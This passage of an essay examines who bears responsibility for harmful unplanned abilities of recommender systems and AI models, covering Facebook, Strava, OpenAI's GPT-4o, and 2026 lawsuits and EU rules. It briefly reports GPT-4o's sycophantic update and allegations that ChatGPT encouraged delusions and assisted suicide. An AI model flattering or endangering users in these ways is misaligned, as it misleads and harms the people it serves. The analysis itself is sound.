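### After somebody notices

The excuse is much weaker once somebody has noticed the ability, because the second premise is then false. The third premise may still be true, since nobody controls everything users do, but the company controls whether to keep running the system as it is. Thompson argues that people who know about a harmful flaw in an organization and have the power to fix it can be responsible for the results if they don't, even when the harm is very large. At best, the excuse covers only the time before somebody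 notices the ability, which is the third of the four stages.

Continuing to run the system can be acceptable. A search company, for instance, may reasonably keep records that could expose someone's illness if the records are valuable enough and well protected. But the company now needs a reason it could give to the people affected.

Concealing an ability is harder to justify because it stops those people from protecting themselves. *Trust as a Test for Unethical Persuasive Design* offers a useful test based on the philosopher Annette Baier's work on trust. A design is unethical if users would stop trusting the company once they learned how its product influences them.

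A company that exploits an unplanned capability is as responsible for it as if it had planned it. Facebook's users tagged photographs to help their friends find them, but the company became responsible for face recognition when it used the tags to build it.

Facebook's ranking formula is a good test of these distinctions. In January 2018, managers said they wanted more conversation among friends and family. Even if we grant that they could not have predicted how much hostility the formula would reward, their staff were telling them by 2019. The company made only limited changes at first, and the formula still gave the angry emoji some weight until September 2020.

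In the company's defence, the evidence was incomplete, and managers had other goals. Thompson compares officials who say they had no choice to a sea captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose his ship. The captain did choose, but we should judge him by the options he had. Facebook had better options than the captain, since users were as active as before when it finally stopped counting the angry emoji. The public learned about most of this only from the documents Haugen copied, so the company also has to answer for concealment. The data scientists who reported the problem had done much of what their position allowed, and most of the blame belongs to the executives who had the information and the authority to act on it.

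OpenAI, by contrast, deserves little blame for what it did after discovering that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic, but more for what it did before the launch. It began withdrawing the update within four days and published an explanation. But staff already knew that sycophancy was a risk, and some testers had sensed a problem. YouTube and Facebook had also spent years dealing with the results of rewarding people's immediate reactions. OpenAI could not have known exactly how the new model would behave, but it had good reason to test for flattery and didn't, so its ignorance was at least partly negligent. Still, its users spent days with the flawed model, whereas Facebook's users spent more than a year with a formula that its staff had criticized.

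If noticing a harm makes a company responsible for it, the company has a reason not to look. Memos by Facebook's own researchers are some of the best evidence against the company, and a rival that never hired such researchers would have left no memos. Deliberate ignorance therefore can't be an excuse, and companies must have a duty to investigate as well as to act on what they find. In practice, though, outsiders find it much easier to criticize a company over a leaked study than for never doing one.

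### Who should pay the ethical debt?

Assigning blame for a harm does not fix it, and fixing it can be expensive. Ward Cunningham introduced the term "technical debt" in 1992, and programmers use it for the extra work that a shortcut creates later. Like the debt on a loan, this work can grow, because other software comes to depend on the flawed part. Cristianini defines ethical debt as the similar cost of fixing ethical problems, including harms to users. For example, he suggests that in areas where people may become addicted, systems should learn only from what users tell them directly, not from watching what users do. Such changes would cost money and might make the products work less well.

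Cristianini doesn't say who should be responsible for ethical debt. With ordinary technical debt, the company that took the shortcut usually does the extra work. Much of the ethical debt falls on people who never agreed to it, which makes it more like pollution than a loan. That is a reason to make the companies that profited pay for the harm. Some of the harm can't be undone, however. Facebook could delete its own face records, but not the photographs that Clearview had already copied.

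A serious objection to making builders pay for all the harm from their work is that they receive only part of its benefit, so they may abandon projects that are good for society overall. Cristianini himself concedes that without these shortcuts there would be no AI industry today, and researchers would still be struggling to write rules for telling a cat from a dog.

Suppose a product would be worth $100 million to its users and earn its maker $20 million in profit, but cause $60 million of harm to other people. A $5 million precaution would prevent half of that harm.

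| The maker pays for | What the maker does | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None of the harm | Builds it without the precaution | $60 million |
| All of the harm | Doesn't build it | $0 |
| Only the harm it could cheaply have prevented | Builds it with the precaution | $85 million |

If the maker had to pay for everything, it would lose $15 million even with the precaution, so it would give up. The third rule works best here, and it is close to the 1999 standard because it holds makers responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and avoided. But these numbers are invented, and different ones could change the answer. If the harm remaining after the precaution were $130 million, the product would do more harm than good, and only the second rule would stop it.

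The third rule also leaves $30 million of harm that the maker does not pay for. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A similar scheme could cover the $30 million, so that the victims don't pay for a product that benefits everyone else.

### Developers, deployers, users and states

Matthias's candle suggests a fair way to divide the duties: people should answer for what they can know and control. Developers know most about how they trained a system and can test it before anyone else has access, so they should look for unplanned abilities, describe what they find and fix what they can. Deployers, the organizations that put a system to use, know more about the setting. A school that adopts a chatbot as a tutor knows that the users are children, which the developer may not. A clear warning from the developer passes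 some of the responsibility on to the school, but a vague statement that the model may make mistakes passes on very little, since the school can't act on it.

Users are responsible for what they deliberately do with a system, such as asking a model to break into someone's computer. But they are also convenient to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where, as *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) explains, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over it. When a harm depends on millions of people's data, as with inferences from Likes, one user's caution does almost nothing to prevent it.

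States can act where no single company or user can. They can require every competitor to test, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one, and they can organize the insurance. States also have duties as users, since their armies and police forces are among those who exploit unplanned abilities.

The Strava case involves all of these parties. The Navy contractor who logged his runs around a base in the Middle East could have stopped recording them. His employer and the US military could have enforced rules against it, and the Pentagon had known about the threat for seven years. Strava could have hidden every workout unless the user chose to share it, though this would have hurt an app built around sharing. Hiding only the workouts near bases might have left revealing blanks on the map. If Kiener is right, the contractor's carelessness does not reduce Strava's or the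 military's responsibility. His carelessness was also the easiest failure to predict, because a safeguard that depends on thousands of people remembering to change a setting will fail whenever one of them forgets.

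## What have courts and lawmakers decided?

In 2026 American juries and judges ordered Meta and YouTube to pay for harm from apps designed to hold attention. Another American court ordered Google to share data it had collected from its users. EU law now requires the largest companies to look for dangers before they cause harm.

### What an injured person has to prove

Somebody who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused them harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if

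B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the chance of harm without it and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a bedtime lock would cost an app $2 million, and would prevent harm worth $50,000 to one in every 100,000 of its 10 million young users. The expected harm is 100 × $50,000, or $5 million, so leaving out the lock is careless.

Jurors seldom do this calculation, but it shows why foreseeability matters. A company has to estimate P before anyone is hurt, so courts ask what a reasonable company would have expected at the time. They usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In Hughes v Lord Advocate, which Britain's highest court decided in 1963, Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned one of two boys playing there. Nobody could have predicted the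 explosion, but a child burning himself on a lamp was easy to predict, so the boy won.

A defective design claim concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. In many American states, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn people. These claims don't require proof that the maker intended the harm, so it is no defence that the harm was unplanned, though it is often a defence that nobody could have known of the risk.

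### From content to design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act long shielded American platforms from most such claims. In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards and so acted like a publisher. Congress reversed that result the next year with Section 230, which bars courts from treating a platform as "the publisher or speaker" of information provided by someone else. In 2019 a federal appeals court applied this rule to Facebook's recommendations, reasoning that publishers have always chosen what to show to whom.

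Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) made lawsuits over content look even harder to win. Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of helping the group by hosting and recommending its videos. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding an attack requires knowing and substantial help. The justices described the algorithms as "agnostic" about content, since they matched the group's videos to likely viewers in the same way as any other videos. The Court based its decision on an anti-terrorism law and did not rule on Section 230.

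The algorithms treated all content alike, which helped the companies because the relatives had to prove that the companies had helped knowingly. The same fact could count against them in a negligence case, where a plaintiff can ask why nobody checked what the software was promoting.

Anderson v. TikTok (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking game to her. In the summer of 2024, the Supreme Court had described a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. The appeals court concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's speech as well as the user's. Section 230 protects platforms from liability only for other people's speech, so the court revived the mother's lawsuit.

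This reasoning has a drawback for plaintiffs, because the First Amendment may protect a company's own speech. The Supreme Court had also declined to say whether its view applied to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, as engagement rankings roughly do. Other courts disagree with the Anderson decision. In 2025 a different federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

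Other plaintiffs avoided the dispute over recommendations by suing over features. Lemmon v. Snap (2021) concerned three young men who died in a car that reached 123 miles an hour. Their parents blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. An appeals court let the case proceed because Snap had designed the filter itself and could have removed it without changing anything a user posted.

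Thousands of later plaintiffs said that social media had harmed them as children, and in 2023 two judges in California decided which of their claims could proceed. In state court, Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the claims that the apps were defective products but allowed negligence claims. In federal court, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered each feature separately. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks but held that Section 230 barred claims over the lack of default time limits and overnight blocks, because those restrictions would have made the companies publish less of what users post.

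### The Los Angeles verdict

Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, brought the first of the state cases to reach a jury. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on infinite scroll, which keeps a feed from ever ending, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. In March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It also found that the companies had failed to warn users about the risks, according to Scientific American (2026). ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

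The companies had planned features such as infinite scroll. YouTube had also planned to hold attention, since from 2012 it had trained its recommender to increase viewing time. The companies could still say they hadn't planned the harm to users like Kaley, and negligence doesn't require intent. But the finding of negligence means the jury thought a reasonably careful company would have foreseen the harm and done more to prevent it. The punitive damages imply worse conduct, because California law allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety.

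Meta's main defence is that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This doesn't fully answer the verdict, because a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only one. It is a fairer comment on the science. Scientific American describes research that finds an addictive effect roughly like that of gambling, but also evidence that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on well-being than those who don't use it. The jury decided what probably happened to one woman, not what social media does to teenagers on average.

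YouTube argued that it is a video service, not social media. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), lawyers for both companies also repeatedly questioned whether the evidence involved content that Section 230 protects. The Section 230 argument seems stronger on appeal, because an endless feed wouldn't addict anyone without posts, and a jury can't easily separate the effect of the scrolling from the effect of the posts. Kaley's side can reply that the companies could have shown her the same posts in a feed that stopped.

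Judge Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, leaving their detailed arguments for later. The $6 million verdict is trivial for either company, but the case was a test for thousands of similar ones.

The second Los Angeles test case ended during jury selection. Meta settled on 30 October, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports. Snap, the remaining defendant, settled three days later with two teenagers who blamed its app for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

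### New Mexico and the other states

States can sue without proving what happened to any one child. New Mexico accused Meta of harming children and breaking the state's law against unfair business practices. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million.

In August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the public shares, such as clean water. Maruf's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567 million* (2026) reports that the ruling compared Meta's conduct to polluting. Meta must pay the $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports a finding that Meta intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay,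 notifications and recommendations to keep users, especially teenagers, on its platforms longer, which would make holding attention a goal rather than a side effect. Meta disagreed with both decisions and said it would appeal.

The judge did not order Meta to change its algorithms. He was concerned that such an order might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026).

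A separate New Mexico case, over what Meta told Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, led to a far larger penalty. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations, or about $219 billion at $5,000 each. In October another judge reduced this to $25 billion, growing by 15% a year until Meta pays, as Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. The penalty was for misleading people about Meta's system, regardless of whether anyone had planned what the system could do.

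Most other states settled. Their federal trial began before Judge Gonzalez Rogers on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later, before Zuckerberg had testified. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms. Users under 18 get a daily time limit and an overnight block that only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide the number of likes from them, offer them a feed that is not personalized and accept an independent auditor. Some terms depend on what other companies do, and MLex (2026) gives the payments:

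| | Meta alone | If other major platforms adopt similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Payment over ten years | At least $12.1 billion | $5 billion more |

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement the same day and that it gave Meta six months to change its products. The states might not have won the time limits and overnight blocks at trial, because she had ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims over the lack of these features.

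Meta (2026) urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, even though this could cost it the extra $5 billion. It may fear that teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram will open a rival's app. Meta can easily afford the payments. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, puts the company's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so even the full amount comes to less than 1% of revenue a year.

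The Center for Digital Democracy, an American advocacy group, objected that the settlement changes features but leaves alone the advertising that makes attention valuable. *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), its statement, describes holding young people's attention as "the business model working as intended". This is a good argument against calling Meta's ability to hold their attention a side effect, but a less convincing criticism of the remedy, because a time limit restricts how much attention Meta can sell, whatever its motives. The limit will probably do more than the optional feed, since a chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by only about a fifth in the 2020 experiment.

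### Making Google share what it learned

In the antitrust case against Google, the problem was that Google had paid to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, which left its rivals with too few clicks to learn from. The case required a different remedy because nobody wanted search engines to stop learning from clicks.

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement, but he banned exclusive contracts. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors a snapshot of parts of its index and some of the query and click data it uses to build its ranking systems. Google does not have to share its advertising data. The judge noted that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines, so chatbot makers may also be able to benefit from the order.

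Sharing search data risks revealing who users are, as AOL's release of search logs did in 2006. The order requires Google to protect users' privacy before it shares the data, and a technical committee is to advise on how. But the rare queries that rivals most need are also the most likely to identify somebody.

Google's experience in Europe shows how hard it is to help rival search engines while protecting people's privacy. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, already requires Google to share anonymized search data. Google offered only queries that at least 30 signed-in users had typed within 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a small rival, complained that this left out about 99% of queries. A lower threshold would help rivals more, but it would also expose more people.

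Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Judge Mehta to suspend the data-sharing in the meantime. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February.

### A duty to look ahead

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies whose platform or search engine has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for potential harms in advance, not just answer lawsuits afterward. Under Article 34, they must assess every year the risks from their service's design, its algorithms and how people use it. They must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover "actual or foreseeable" effects on elections, fundamental rights, children and mental well-being, among other things. Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable measures against the risks they find, such as changing a recommender system.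 The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission does not have to find an injured person or prove what caused the injury. The duty also makes deliberate ignorance less useful to a company, since it breaks the law if it never looks.

TikTok Lite is the clearest example so far. In April 2024 TikTok launched this version of its app in France and Spain with a scheme that paid users in points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission objected that TikTok had not first assessed whether the scheme could be addictive. In response, TikTok suspended the scheme within days, before anyone had measured its harm, and in August it made a binding promise not to bring the scheme back in the EU.

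Cases about established features have taken longer. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the shopping site Temu had relied on general information about its industry instead of examining its own marketplace. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its recommender. Companies can contest such findings before the Commission makes a final decision. In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million, to X for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising database and denying data to researchers. Those violations fall under other articles of the Act.

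The size threshold also leaves gaps, because a service with far fewer users can still be dangerous. These duties might well not have applied to Strava's 2017 heatmap, which drew on about 10 million athletes worldwide.

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

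A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Developers who follow it must always examine four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also search for other dangers, and would have to find any new one this way.

Computing power is not always a good proxy for what a model can do, since researchers have cheaply made a small model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The Commission can add a smaller model to the group, but only after someone notices its abilities.

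### Chatbots in court

Chatbot companies now face claims similar to those against Meta. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported that month in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI". They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits.

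Section 230 will probably protect OpenAI less than it has protected Facebook, because a chatbot generates its own answers instead of passing on what a user posted. The two members of Congress who wrote the section have said it was not meant to cover such text. In an early case against another company, Character.AI, a mother blamed its chatbots for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue claims that the app was a defectively designed product, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

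Foreseeability may also be easier to prove against chatbot makers than it was against social networks. OpenAI has publicly explained how GPT-4o came to flatter people, so it can hardly argue that nobody could have expected a later model to do the same.

The EU has gone further by rewriting its rules for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

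The directive deals directly with machines like Matthias's elevator. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning or gain new features after its sale. The preamble adds that a maker who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that results.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or invasions of privacy, so someone whose Likes revealed his sexual orientation to an employer would have to sue under another law. The preamble also excludes information as such, so courts must decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is a software defect or just information.

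Makers can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. The test is what the best available knowledge could have revealed, so a maker that didn't look can't rely on its own ignorance. A company that keeps updating its AI model still controls it, so it has to keep up with what researchers learn.
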